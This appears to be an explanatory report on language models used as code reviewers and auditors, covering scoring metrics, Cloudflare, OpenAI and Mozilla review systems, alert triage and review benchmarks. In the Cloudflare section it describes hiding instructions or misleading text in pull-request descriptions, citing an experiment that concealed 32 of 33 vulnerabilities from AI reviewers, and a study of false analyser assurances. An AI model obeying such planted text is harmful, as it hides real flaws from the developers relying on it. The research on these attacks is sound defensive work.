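# Language models that audit code and draft governance documents, and how people oversee them

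## What an audit involves and how its accuracy is measured

An audit checks something against stated requirements. The auditor gathers evidence, compares it with the requirements and reports any mismatches. Someone must then fix each mismatch, explain it or accept the risk. Over the last few years, organisations have begun to give parts of this work to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which take instructions in ordinary language and produce text or code. An AI auditor is a language model, together with its tools and instructions, that examines code, a document or another AI system and reports any problems.

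*Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), a guidance standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), provides a common vocabulary for audits. The auditee is the person, organization or thing being audited. Audit criteria are the requirements it is checked against, which can come from a law, a contract, an industry standard or a company's own policy. Evidence is verifiable information relevant to the criteria, including records and statements of fact. A finding is the result of comparing the evidence with the criteria. ISO counts conformity as a finding too, but in work on AI auditors the word nearly always means one claimed defect, risk or breach.

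Graduate School USA's *Audit Findings*, a guide for auditors, divides a full finding into criteria, condition, effect, cause and recommendation. Suppose a company's rules require its website to reject oversized uploads (the criterion), but the code accepts them (the condition) because a developer dropped the check during a rewrite (the cause). A stranger can therefore crash the server (the effect), and the auditor recommends restoring the check. A language model that reports only "this function may be unsafe" has guessed at the condition, and a person has to work out the rest before anyone can act.

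The definition of an audit also requires independence. ERA's *Audit*, a glossary entry from the European Union Agency for Railways, reproduces an older ISO note requiring that auditors not be responsible for what they audit. They may still work for the same organisation. ISO distinguishes internal audits, audits by a customer or another interested party, and audits by an outside certification body or a regulator. The purpose is accountability. GAO's *Government Auditing Standards 2024 Revision* (2024), from the US Government Accountability Office, describes its rules as a means to reliable audits that others can use to hold managers and officials to account.

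ISO defines an auditor as a person, so on a strict reading an AI auditor is a tool used by a human auditor. According to *Remote Audits, AI, and Risk Take Center Stage in ISO 19011:2026* (2026), a summary by the food-safety certification firm FSNS, the latest edition of ISO 19011 recognises that auditors may use AI tools to analyse information, and it leaves the human auditor responsible for evaluating the evidence.

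### The jobs and the documents

Code review is the most established of the jobs. Before a change joins a project's main code, another developer normally reads it. *A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices in Pre-LLM* (Khan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team decides which changes deserve attention, collects the background to each one, judges whether it is correct and safe, and sends it back to its author until it is fit to merge. Language models mostly judge changes and comment on them. The criteria are often loose, combining project conventions with the general expectation that the program should work.

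Another job is drafting governance documents, the records an organisation uses to manage or account for a system's risks. The model then writes what an auditor will later read, which is not really auditing, although the same assistant may also criticise an existing draft. A model can also compare a finished document with a set of rules. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) is a test of this task based on the EU's AI Act. Finally, a model can test another AI system directly by giving it questions or staged tasks and reporting any behaviour that breaks a rule.

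*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true, from evaluation, which measures or analyses the properties of a system or an organisation. If a model reads a company's paperwork and finds a paragraph promising that trained staff can stop the system at any time, it has confirmed only that the company made the promise. Checking whether staff can actually do this would take logs, interviews or a demonstration, which is why Brundage and colleagues want auditors of the leading AI companies to have deep access to non-public information.

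Attempts to automate reviewing predate today's language models. Khan and colleagues collected 99 papers on code review from 2015 to 2025, and 58 of them predate large language models, when researchers relied on hand-made rules and conventional machine learning. Those researchers tended to treat the steps of a review as separate problems. Fourteen datasets from the earlier period test whether a program can understand or analyse a code change, but only one from the later period does, because a language model now typically reads the change and writes the comment in one pass. By 2024 OpenAI had trained a model, CriticGPT, to point out errors in code that ChatGPT had written. Work on governance documents is more recent, and there is much less of it.

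Four kinds of governance document come up often. A risk register is a table with one row for each risk. *Improving risk registers with an AI assistant* (Westergård, 2025) lists the usual columns: an identification number, a description, a ranking by measures such as likelihood and impact, an owner, the actions meant to reduce the risk, and the relevant dates. An impact assessment starts with the people a system will affect. It describes the system's purpose, who could gain or suffer from it and how, and what the organisation will do about the harms. Technical documentation records how a developer built and tested a system. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk systems use it to show that they meet requirements in areas such as data, human oversight and cybersecurity. Marino and colleagues report that little or none of this documentation is public. An AI developer publishes a system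 card about a model or product, usually at release, with test results, known risks and safeguards. Brundage and colleagues note that these cards often cite outside testers.

Each of these documents contains some items that are easy to check and some that are not. Anyone can see whether every row of a risk register lists an owner. It is harder to judge whether a likelihood of "2 out of 5" is right, because that depends on facts that are not in the register, and two experienced risk managers may well give different numbers. An auditor's accuracy therefore needs to be scored differently for the two kinds of item.

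### Precision, recall and the share of faulty cases

Where a case has a right answer, scoring is a matter of counting. The scorer needs reference labels, a set of answers that usually comes from human experts, and compares the auditor's findings with them. A finding that turns out not to be a defect is a false positive, or false alarm. Precision is the share of the reported findings that are correct. Recall is the share of the real defects that the auditor reports. The F1 score combines the two:

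F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two. If 10% of the lines in a batch of code are faulty, a tool that flags every line has a recall of 100% and a precision of 10%. Its F1 score is about 18%, whereas the ordinary average of 55% would make the tool look more accurate than it is.

A reviewer, human or machine, might catch 80% of faulty code changes and wrongly flag 10% of sound ones. In a batch of 1,000 changes with 100 faulty ones, it would raise 80 correct alarms and 90 false ones, so 47% of its alarms would be right. In a batch of 1,000 from a more careful team, with only 20 faulty changes, the same reviewer would raise 16 correct alarms and 98 false ones, so 14% would be right.

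Only the share of faulty cases, known as the base rate, has changed. The reviewer is no worse than before. The table adds a batch in which half the changes are faulty, as they might be in a test set assembled for convenience. Recall is 80% in every row.

| Faulty changes per 1,000 | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Precision | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 | 100 | 50 | 89% | 0.84 | 85.0% |
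| 100 | 80 | 20 | 90 | 47% | 0.59 | 89.0% |
| 20 | 16 | 4 | 98 | 14% | 0.24 | 89.8% |

The accuracy figures in the last column are misleading. Accuracy here is the share of all 1,000 changes that the reviewer classifies correctly, and it rises even as a larger share of the reviewer's alarms are false, because sound changes come to dominate the batch and the reviewer passes 90% of those correctly. A reviewer that never flagged anything would be 98% accurate on the bottom row but would catch no faults. An accuracy of 90% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many of the cases were faulty, and a precision figure from a test set does not carry over to a project with a different base rate of faults.

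When defects are rare, a reviewer can improve its precision more by flagging fewer sound changes than by catching more faulty ones. In the example, 20 of 1,000 changes are faulty. A reviewer that caught all 20 but still flagged 10% of the sound changes would raise its precision only from 14% to 17%. To make half its flags correct at the original recall, it would have to cut the share of sound changes it flags from 10% to about 1.6%. False flags add work for whoever does the triage, which means checking whether a finding is real, how serious it is and who must act on it. In the bottom row, that person checks 98 false flags to find 16 real faults.

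This arithmetic assumes that the reviewer's two rates stay the same from one batch to the next, but the faults in a careful team's code may be harder to catch. Measuring recall also requires a complete list of the real defects, which nobody has for software in use, so published figures measure recall only against the defects that experts have labelled. If an auditor finds a real bug that the experts missed, the scorer can count it as a false positive and lower the auditor's score. These scores also don't reflect severity unless somebody weights the findings, so a misspelt comment counts as much as a security hole that lets strangers read customer records.

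### Scores for cases where experts disagree

Legal compliance and risk ratings often lack a single right answer. Marino and colleagues asked three legally trained readers to score each of their documents from 1 to 5 for probable compliance. The readers' agreement was 0.651 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and the researchers call this moderate. When experts disagree this much, it makes more sense to measure how close a model's scores come to theirs than how often the model is right.

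That closeness can mean either *validity* or *reliability*. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* defines validity as agreement with a gold standard and reliability as agreement with another rater. A model that matches a panel of lawyers who disagree with one another has shown something closer to reliability, because it reads the documents much as the lawyers do and the lawyers may be wrong.

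The simplest measure is the percentage of cases on which two raters agree, but some of that agreement is due to chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this with the formula kappa = (Po − Pe) ÷ (1 − Pe), where Po is the observed agreement and Pe is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For scores that have an order, weighted kappa penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. In the quadratic version, the penalty is proportional to the square of the gap, so a two-point gap counts four times as much as a one-point gap.

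*A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability of multi-observer ordinal data* (Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix, 2024) gives a medical example in which two experts sorted 33 recordings of babies' heart rates during birth into normal, suspicious and pathological. They agreed on 23, or 70%. Given how often each expert used each category, chance alone would produce about 33% agreement, so plain kappa is 0.55. All ten disagreements were between adjacent categories, and weighted kappa gives partial credit for these. It is 0.66 with linear weights, where the penalty grows in proportion to the distance between categories, and 0.77 with quadratic weights. A kappa therefore means little unless the reader knows which version it is. *Kappa statistic considerations in evaluating inter-rater reliability between two raters* recommends reporting both weighted forms when some disagreements matter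 more than others.

Rank correlation, usually Spearman's rho, measures how closely the model's ordering of the documents matches the experts', regardless of the scores themselves. A model that gave every document one point more than the experts did would have a perfect rank correlation of 1. It would be good enough for deciding which documents to read first, but bad for deciding which ones pass, because its scores would be too high.

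The mean signed difference detects that fault. It is the average of the model's score minus the experts' score, so on a compliance scale a positive value means the model is more lenient than the experts. In the heart-rate example, the second expert chose the more serious category in all ten disagreements. The resulting signed difference of +0.30 categories suggests a stricter reader, since random errors would have gone in both directions. However, errors in opposite directions cancel out, so a model that is two points too generous on half the documents and two points too harsh on the rest has a mean signed difference of zero. Researchers therefore often report the mean absolute error too, which averages the size of the differences regardless of direction.

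Agreement scores also depend on the base rate. If two reviewers each pass 95 of 100 documents, they would agree on about 90% by chance. If they actually agree on 92, with 91 passes and one failure, their kappa is only 0.16. In the scenarios that *High Agreement and High Prevalence* covers, this effect begins to appear once more than about 60% of the cases fall into one category. A low kappa on a batch of mostly compliant documents may therefore reflect the batch as much as the reviewers. Looking at the few documents that failed is the way to find out.

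## How a language model reviews source code

A code review usually starts when a developer proposes a change to a project's main code. GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, calls the proposal a pull request, and its competitor GitLab calls it a merge request. The proposal contains a *diff*, which lists the lines the change adds and removes, and usually a short description of its purpose. The project's full set of files is called its repository.

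In the earlier example of the website that lost its check on oversized uploads, the diff would show a deleted line. A model can flag the deletion as possibly dangerous from the diff alone, but it has to search the repository to find out whether another file already enforces the limit.

Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes how the company, which runs network and security services for websites, uses language models to review code changes. Cloudflare first tried sending the diff to a model and asking it to find bugs. The model reported syntax errors that did not exist and recommended error handling for functions that already had it. Cloudflare then built a system that divides the review among several models.

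### From the changed lines to a comment

The system first removes files that nobody needs to review, such as lists of package versions. A change of ten lines or fewer then normally goes to one general reviewer. A change of more than 100 lines, or any change to files that deal with logins or encryption, goes to up to seven reviewers, each a separate model session with its own instructions. One looks for security holes, another looks for slow code, and a third checks the change against Cloudflare's internal engineering rules.

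The security reviewer's instructions list what to report, such as passwords written into the code, and what to leave out, such as risks that depend on unlikely conditions. Cloudflare considers the second list more valuable, because without it the model produces so many theoretical warnings that developers soon learn to ignore them. Each reviewer reads the relevant parts of the diff and can open other files or search the repository. In the upload example, the security reviewer would see the deleted check, look for another limit on file size and, if it found none, report the problem with a severity grade. Cloudflare's grades are critical (the fault will cause an outage or an attacker could exploit it), warning and suggestion.

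The performance reviewer might report the same missing check, because a huge file would slow the server down. Another model, the coordinator, removes duplicate findings and drops any that are speculative, trivial or contrary to the project's conventions. It reads the source files to check uncertain findings. Cloudflare used its most capable models as the coordinator, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 as of April 2026, and cheaper ones for most of the reviewing.

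The developer receives a single comment. A critical finding blocks the merge, but one warning in an otherwise clean change does not. A human reviewer can override the system by commenting "break glass", for example to ship an urgent fix. When the developer submits a correction, the system reviews the change again with its earlier findings as input. It closes those the developer has fixed and accepts "won't fix" as an answer.

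Between 10 March and 9 April 2026, the system reviewed 48,095 merge requests an average of 2.7 times each. The median review took 3 minutes 39 seconds, and the average cost was $1.19. The system produced 159,103 findings, about 1.2 per review. This total probably counts some defects more than once, because the system repeats unfixed findings at each new review. Developers overrode it on 288 merge requests, or 0.6%. That figure, of which Cloudflare is proud, is weak evidence of accuracy, because a developer who disagrees with a warning can usually ignore it without overriding anything. Cloudflare does not publish the share of findings that turned out to be correct.

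The material a model reviews can also mislead it. Whoever submits a change also writes its description, and could hide instructions to the model there. Cloudflare removes text that imitates the markers between parts of the model's input, but this does not protect against a false description. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) cites an experiment by Alexopoulos and colleagues in which misleading pull-request information, refined over repeated attempts, hid 32 of 33 real vulnerabilities from review systems in commercial use.

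### When a comment is worth making

OpenAI has trained a model specifically for code review as part of Codex, its coding agent, which uses tools to work through programming tasks in many steps. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, asked people to judge the model's comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. When GPT-5 was given only the diff, it identified many serious problems but also raised many false alarms. With access to the repository and the ability to run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. OpenAI tested the two additions together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. Training the model for code review further reduced the share of incorrect and unimportant comments.

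A developer can also instruct the same model to report everything it suspects, which raises recall and lowers precision, or only the most serious and certain problems, which does the reverse. OpenAI deliberately gave up some recall because developers stop using a noisy tool. Its reviewer should make the comments that score highest on this formula:

P(correct) × C_saved − C_verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm

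P(correct) and P(incorrect) are the probabilities that the comment is right or wrong. C_saved is the loss that a correct comment prevents, C_verification is the effort of checking the comment, and C_false alarm is the extra damage done by a wrong one. Suppose that catching a real bug saves 60 minutes of later work, checking a comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 20. A comment with a probability P of being right is worth 60P − 10 − 20(1 − P) minutes, or 80P − 30, which is positive only when P is above 37.5%. On average, the comment saves 10 minutes when P is 50% and wastes 10 when P is 25%.

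The confidence needed to justify a comment depends heavily on the stakes. If a bug would take 600 minutes to repair later, a comment is worth making at any confidence above about 5%, so a reviewer looking for serious faults should report many suspicions that will turn out to be wrong. A spelling correction that saves five minutes is not worth ten minutes of checking, even if it is certainly right. This assumes that the model's confidence is realistic. A model that is 90% sure of comments that are right a third of the time will report too much.

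The time needed to check a comment also varies. Trębacz, in a talk also titled *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, described dismissing a Codex comment on some old code and discovering only after an hour's work that it was right. If every check took an hour, even a comment that was certain to be right would save nothing in the 60-minute example. A reviewer that supplies a test showing the bug can shorten the check. If checking took two minutes instead of ten, the threshold would drop from 37.5% to 27.5%.

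By October 2025, the system was reviewing more than 100,000 pull requests a day outside OpenAI. Trębacz and colleagues report that it commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex in the cloud. Of those comments, 46% led the author to change the code, compared with 53% of its comments on human-written pull requests. A code change is only a rough sign that a comment was right, since an author may act on a mistaken comment, or agree with a correct one but postpone the fix. The seven-point gap could mean that the reviewer is less accurate on Codex's code, or that people follow up less on code they did not write. OpenAI concludes that the reviewer is similarly effective on both. The figures do not show how many bugs remained in the 64% of Codex pull requests that received no comment.

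A separate experiment measured how many known problems GPT-5.1-Codex could find again with different thinking budgets, meaning the amount of reasoning it could generate before answering. An earlier reviewer had found these problems, and people had confirmed them. The model caught a large share of the serious ones even when it used a small fraction of the computation that had gone into writing the code. But it consistently found more of the known problems in human-written code than in model-written code, and its recall on model-written code fell faster as the budget shrank. A company that shortens its reviews would therefore lose the most recall on model-written code, which its own staff understand least. Because the experiment covered only known problems, it cannot show whether a longer review also finds new ones.

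OpenAI calls over-reliance a serious risk, because a team may treat a review without comments as proof that the code is safe. In the talk, Trębacz said people had already begun to rely on the reviewer this way. OpenAI reports that fewer merged changes now need a later bug fix, but it gives no numbers. All these results date from 2025, and OpenAI has released several stronger models since.

### Testing a suspicion by running the code

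A model that can run code can test the suspected upload problem. It can start a copy of the website in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment where mistakes do no outside harm, then send the copy a huge file and see whether the server crashes.

OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview*, from March 2026, describes a reviewer that first reads the repository and writes a threat model covering what the system does, what it trusts and where attackers could reach it. The team can correct this model. Codex Security then searches for vulnerabilities and, where possible, tries to reproduce them in a sandbox. According to Techzine's *OpenAI unveils Codex Security to detect vulnerabilities in AI code*, it logs the findings it fails to reproduce, so that developers can check for real flaws it wrongly dismissed. It also proposes a patch but, according to OpenAI's help page *Codex Security*, does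 not change the code automatically.

In one 30-day period, Codex Security scanned more than 1.2 million commits, or saved code changes, and reported 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings. OpenAI says the false positive rate fell by more than half during the trial, but it does not give the rate. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) requires a security engineer to review reports of vulnerabilities that its systems find in other people's software before the reports go out.

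*Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), by Mozilla, the developer of the Firefox browser, describes early attempts in which models such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 read high-risk code without running it. The models raised too many false alarms to be practical. Early in 2026 the AI company Anthropic sent Mozilla bugs that Claude Opus 4.6 had found. Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) reports that there were more than 100 of them and that Mozilla brought in several engineering teams to check and fix them.

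Mozilla then built its own harness, the software around a model that gives it files and tools, runs its tests and filters its output. The harness starts many temporary virtual machines, each with a copy of Firefox and one file to examine. The instruction in effect tells the model that this part of the code contains a bug, and that it must find the bug and build a test case. The model forms a hypothesis, writes a test meant to trigger the bug and runs it. For memory errors, the harness relies on AddressSanitizer, a tool that reports when a running program uses memory incorrectly. If AddressSanitizer reports nothing, the model has to keep working.

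One bug that Mozilla has made public is in how Firefox handles tables on web pages. A table cell can be set to stretch over all the remaining rows, but Firefox stored the number of rows in a field that could not hold a value above 65,535. A short test page with more rows than that made the field overflow. Mozilla's *fuzzers*, programs that feed software huge amounts of random or malformed input, had missed the bug for years. An engineer can open the test page and see the failure, which takes much less time than judging a written argument about the code.

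After the tests, Mozilla's systems compare the new findings with known bugs, and people triage and fix the rest. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, found 271 of the security bugs that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla rated 180 of these high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. In April 2026 Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. The April total included 41 bugs from outside reporters and 111 others that Mozilla found internally with various models and older methods. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort.

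Help Net Security's *What Mozilla learned running an AI security bug hunting pipeline on Firefox* quotes Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead as counting fewer than 15 false positives in all. Even if the 271 bugs were the only correct findings, precision would be at least 95%. Most of the false positives came from tests that changed something an attacker could not change, such as a setting meant for developers. A reproducing test is therefore reliable only if it is limited to changes an attacker could make. When the model looks for ways out of Firefox's sandbox, Mozilla lets it modify the browser's code only inside the process that the attacker is assumed to control already.

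A crash also doesn't show how much harm a bug could do. Mozilla normally grades a bug as high-severity from the type of crash, without building a working attack, because it would rather spend its time finding and fixing more bugs. An attacker would usually have to combine several such bugs to compromise Firefox.

The harness gives strong evidence that a reported bug is real but little evidence of how many bugs were missed. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (November 2026) reported that a newer model had found 81 more high-severity vulnerabilities after several generations of models had already searched Firefox's code. These findings also came with reproducible evidence, according to Clubic's *OpenAI lance GPT-6 Cyber pour traquer les failles et tester leur exploitation*, and the model showed that 30 known problems were more serious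 than Mozilla had thought.

Monthly totals of fixed vulnerabilities are a poor guide to how many bugs remain. Firefox 159, released on 27 October 2026, fixed 167 vulnerabilities. Tamindir's *Firefox 159'da 167 Açık Kapandı, 41'ini OpenAI Bildirdi* notes that Mozilla now gives each internally found memory bug its own public record instead of grouping them. Mozilla's totals from before and after that change are therefore not comparable.

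### Sorting the alerts of static analysers

Long before language models, companies used static analysers, programs that examine code without running it and report anything that looks like a known type of fault. They produce many false alarms. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) examines 433 alerts from the Chinese technology company Tencent, of which 328 were false. Checking one by hand took 10 to 20 minutes, so checking all 433 would take 72 to 144 hours. Systems that combined a language model with further static analysis removed 94% to 98% of the false alarms and kept most of the real bugs.

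Sorting alerts is a narrower job than reviewing a change, because the alert already gives the suspected fault and its location. The model has to decide whether the fault is real. *Using LLMs to Adjudicate Static-Analysis Alerts with Error Reduction Techniques* (Klieber, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the model can request missing definitions, and another program finds and supplies them.

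The same model may classify an alert as real on one run and false on the next. Klieber and colleagues address this with two methods, both of which run the model several times. Their consistency check compares the verdicts. Their reasoning evaluation has the model review the reasoning from each run and choose the best-supported verdict. This method can choose the verdict of a single run that identified an earlier line preventing the error, even when a majority vote would reject it.

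With these methods, three models (o4-mini, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b) had a recall, the share of real bugs that they kept, of at least 98% on each of three sets of test programs. Their specificity, the share of false alerts that they correctly dismissed, was at least 94.8%. If those rates held for the Tencent alerts, a developer would read about 120 alerts instead of 433. About 103 of the 120 would be real and 17 false, and the model would have wrongly dismissed two real bugs. Tencent's code may well be harder than the test programs, though.

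One of the test sets, Juliet, has been public for years. The researchers removed identifying details from its programs, but o4-mini could often still identify them, so it may have seen the answers in training. They therefore base their broader claims mainly on another set, FormAI, for which they wrote their own unpublished labels. Those labels also contained errors, a few of which the researchers recognized after reading the model's explanations. Repeated runs don't catch every mistake either, because a model that misunderstands a piece of code the same way every time will pass the consistency check.

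Running code can also provide independent evidence. Klieber and colleagues had a model write programs to trigger the reported flaws, and a validity check rejected every program aimed at a false alarm. A valid trigger is therefore strong evidence that a flaw is real. *VulnSAGE* (2026) describes a system that uses GPT-5.5 to sort alerts and also tries to reproduce each flaw it judges real. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence that an alert is false, since the model may not have found the right input.

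A system needs evidence that an error cannot happen before it can safely dismiss an alert. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) describes a system called EVIDENT that relies on a conventional analyser for this evidence. The language model only builds a program around the suspect code that is small enough for the analyser to examine. EVIDENT dismisses the alert if the analyser rules the error out and a separate check finds no sign that the small program has cut off the path to the error. Otherwise it keeps the alert, including when the analysis is inconclusive.

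Analysers can also report that code is safe, for instance because a check protects a risky operation. Liu and Gao tested what happens when such a report is wrong. They gave eleven model configurations true or false notes about 916 pairs of functions from C and C++ programs, each pair consisting of a vulnerable function and its fixed version. False notes that a missing check was present reduced the detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points compared with true notes. False notes that a check was missing never significantly reduced accuracy, apparently because the models looked for the check and found it.

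Telling the models to be sceptical did not reliably help. It did help to check each note against the code in a separate model call and show the reviewer which notes had failed. On 300 new pairs, this raised one model's accuracy under false assurances by 12 points, but a second model's gain was smaller and could have been due to chance. The models saw each function in isolation, so a reviewer with the whole repository might do better. Even so, when a language model reads an analyser's output, the assurances need checking more than the alarms, although the usual practice is to check the alarms and accept the assurances.

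### Defects that no running test can confirm

Tests miss some defects because the test environment is too small. In an example from Cloudflare, a change to how one program exchanges data with others might break three programs elsewhere in the company. The reviewer can point out the change, but it cannot confirm that the other teams have updated their code. Race conditions, bugs that appear only when two operations happen in a particular order, are also hard to see in a diff. Mozilla's harness reproduced several by running the browser, in one case flooding it with thousands of pieces of data to give the bug more time to appear. But a run without a crash is only weak evidence that the bug is absent, because the necessary timing may not have occurred.

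Code can run without errors and still apply the wrong business rule. Suppose a shop has promised customers a 12% discount on large orders, but its code gives them 10%. A model can write a test for the discount, but if it takes the expected figure from the code, the test will pass even though the discount is wrong. If the repository includes the contract, the model can compare the code with it. Otherwise, someone who knows about the promise has to notice the mistake.

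Missing requirements are harder still. If the law requires a company to let users delete their accounts and nobody has built that feature, the diff contains no suspicious line and there is no behaviour to reproduce. A test could show that deletion doesn't work, but only after someone has told the model that it should. A test also can't settle whether support staff should see customers' payment details. Trębacz makes a similar point about developers' intentions, which are often missing from what the reviewer sees, so it has to guess them.

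Written rules help a language model review code. Cloudflare's reviewer for internal engineering rules produced 9,654 findings in its first month, and the editable threat model in Codex Security lets a team state which users and inputs it trusts. People still have to decide what the rules should be, even for some security flaws. In one of the bugs that Mozilla published, an attacker who already controlled the process that displays web pages could send an image of their choice to a more trusted process in the browser. This would do harm only if the image decoder had a second, hypothetical flaw. A test can show that the image arrives, but engineers have to decide whether the trusted process should accept it.

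## How code reviewers score on pull-request benchmarks

A pull-request benchmark gives several reviewers the same code changes and compares their comments with a list of known defects. Whoever builds one has to decide where the changes come from, who lists the defects, and how to tell whether a comment and a listed defect concern the same problem. These choices can affect a score more than switching models does. In tests published in 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap Anthropic model, had F1 scores of 0.85, 0.55, 0.36 and 0.07 on four sets of changes.

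### How the benchmarks are built

*Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Kumar, Bararia and Raj, 2026) plants defects in code, so the location of each one is known exactly. It produces 100 faulty changes using 13 small routines that each introduce one kind of mistake, such as removing a check for missing data or letting a loop run one step too far. *Sphinx* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write its own attempt at a real change, then turns the differences between that attempt and the code the project finally merged into a checklist of points for a review to raise. One in ten of the Sphinx changes is clean, and the only right answer to these is "No comment". They count for only 10% of the score, so a reviewer that always finds something to criticise can still score 90%.

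Because planted mistakes tend to be small and familiar, other benchmarks use real pull requests and often take their list of defects from human reviewers' comments. These comments may rarely be wrong. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026), a benchmark on the files that tell coding agents how to behave in a project, checked 1,987 review comments and rejected only 25 as mistaken. But human reviewers write down only what they notice and think worth raising, so the list is usually incomplete.

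Matching comments to the listed defects is another source of error, because two people can describe the same bug in different words. *From Static to Dynamic* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared several automatic matching methods with the verdicts of four experienced developers. Two measures of word overlap had a weighted kappa of 0.21 and 0.27 for agreement with the developers. Language models used to judge whether a comment identified a particular listed defect reached 0.67 to 0.73. Model judges are now common, although they also make mistakes.

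In their survey of code-review research, Khan and colleagues call for benchmarks that run the code. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) present one, c-CRAB, in *Code Review Agent Benchmark*. They used a model to turn human review comments into tests that fail on the original change and pass once the problem is fixed. The reviewer under test comments on the change, a separate coding agent revises the code to follow those comments, and the reviewer gets credit if the revised code passes the tests.

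### Planted faults and real pull requests

In June 2026 Kumar and colleagues compared five models on 150 samples, made up of their 100 planted faults and 50 pull requests that fixed bugs in well-known open-source projects such as React and Flask. Raj works for VibeOps, a vendor of automated code review, and all five models used the company's prompt. VibeOps makes none of the models, but it would presumably benefit from a finding that a cheap one is good enough.

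| Model | F1, planted faults | F1, real pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.847 | 0.066 |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.804 | 0.007 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.796 | 0.050 |
| GLM-5 Turbo | 0.774 | 0.008 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.753 | 0.038 |

Kumar and colleagues conclude that planted faults make models look more than ten times as capable as they are. But the researchers used software to label the bugs in the real pull requests, without marking any by hand. It treated each block of lines that a fix removed or changed as the location of a bug, so some unrelated tidying probably counted as a defect too. The paper's totals work out to almost five labels per real pull request, while Haiku made an average of two comments. Even if every comment had been right, Haiku would have found only about 40% of the supposed bugs.

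The paper does not mention reversing the fixes before showing them to the models, which may be a worse problem. If the models saw the fixes as submitted, the bugs were in lines that the fixes were already correcting, and a sensible reviewer would have had little to report.

Kumar and colleagues also ran Haiku and Sonnet on 50 real pull requests from a benchmark by the company Martian, for which people had listed 136 issues. Haiku's F1 was 0.364, more than five times the 0.066 it scored on the other real pull requests. The two sets differ in both code and labels, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the labels. Still, the 0.066 is poor evidence of how well Haiku would review an ordinary pull request.

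The paper attributes the drop mainly to size, since Haiku's F1 fell from 0.66 on changes of under ten lines to 0.04 on those of more than 150. In this data, though, size is hard to separate from origin, because the median planted change has 5 lines and the median real one has 117. *CodeReviewBench* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence because it compares real pull requests with one another. F1 was nearly 28 percentage points lower on changes of at least 1,000 lines than on those of 50 or fewer, almost entirely because recall was lower.

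Haiku beat Sonnet, a larger model that cost about three times as much per review, by 0.365 to 0.343 on all 150 samples and by 0.364 to 0.271 on Martian's set. Haiku scored higher because it commented more. It had higher recall than Sonnet on both sets, but lower precision. When Kumar and colleagues weighted the 150-sample results by severity, Sonnet scored higher, by 0.543 to 0.485. A team that mainly wants to catch serious bugs could reasonably choose Sonnet.

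The paper's claim that combining models brings no gain is doubtful. Kumar and colleagues say they kept every finding that either of two models reported. That cannot reduce the number of real bugs found, yet their table shows recall falling from 0.293 for Haiku alone to 0.226 for Haiku with Sonnet, while precision rises. This is the pattern to expect if they had kept only the findings both models reported. On c-CRAB, combining tools did help. The best of four tools passed 32.1% of the tests, and 41.5% were passed by at least one of them. Models do miss some of the same problems, however, and in 19 of the 150 samples none of the five models found anything.

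### Tests written from human comments

c-CRAB contains 234 tests from 184 pull requests. In March 2026 Claude Code passed 32.1% of them, Devin Review 24.8%, the open-source PR-Agent 23.1% and Codex 20.1%. The paper gives human reviewers 100%, but this is not a measurement of human skill. The researchers wrote the tests from human comments and discarded every comment that their coding agent could not act on successfully.

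Most of the tests (82%) inspect the text of the code without running it, and these can be too strict. In one case, a developer had added a database field with a 200-character limit. The human reviewer asked for a field type without a limit. Claude Code flagged the same limit but suggested raising it to 400 or documenting it. The test checked for the unlimited type, so Claude Code got no credit.

On the 42 tests that run the code, Claude Code, Codex and PR-Agent each passed 38.1%, and Devin passed 31.0%. Codex's last place overall therefore comes entirely from the tests that inspect text. Codex also wrote fewer comments than Claude Code, 324 against 1,336, so the coding agent had less feedback to act on.

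### Reviews that last several rounds

Real code reviews often go back and forth, so Zheng and colleagues built MCR-Bench, published in August 2026, to test models on reviews with several rounds. It has 2,269 tasks, each with two to ten rounds. In each round, the model sees the current change and the discussion so far. It must list the defects and say whether each is new, still open, resolved or reopened. To create the reference labels, a model extracted defects from the reviewers' comments three times. The researchers kept only the tasks on which all three runs agreed, and experienced developers then checked the results.

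Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest F1, at 0.551, followed by GPT-5.2 at 0.542 and Gemini 3 Flash at 0.532. Qwen3 Max came last with 0.357. The reference list consists of defects that human reviewers raised, and the models can read the earlier discussion, so a model can get some of its score by repeating a point someone has already made. An F1 of 0.55 is therefore hard to compare with scores from a first review.

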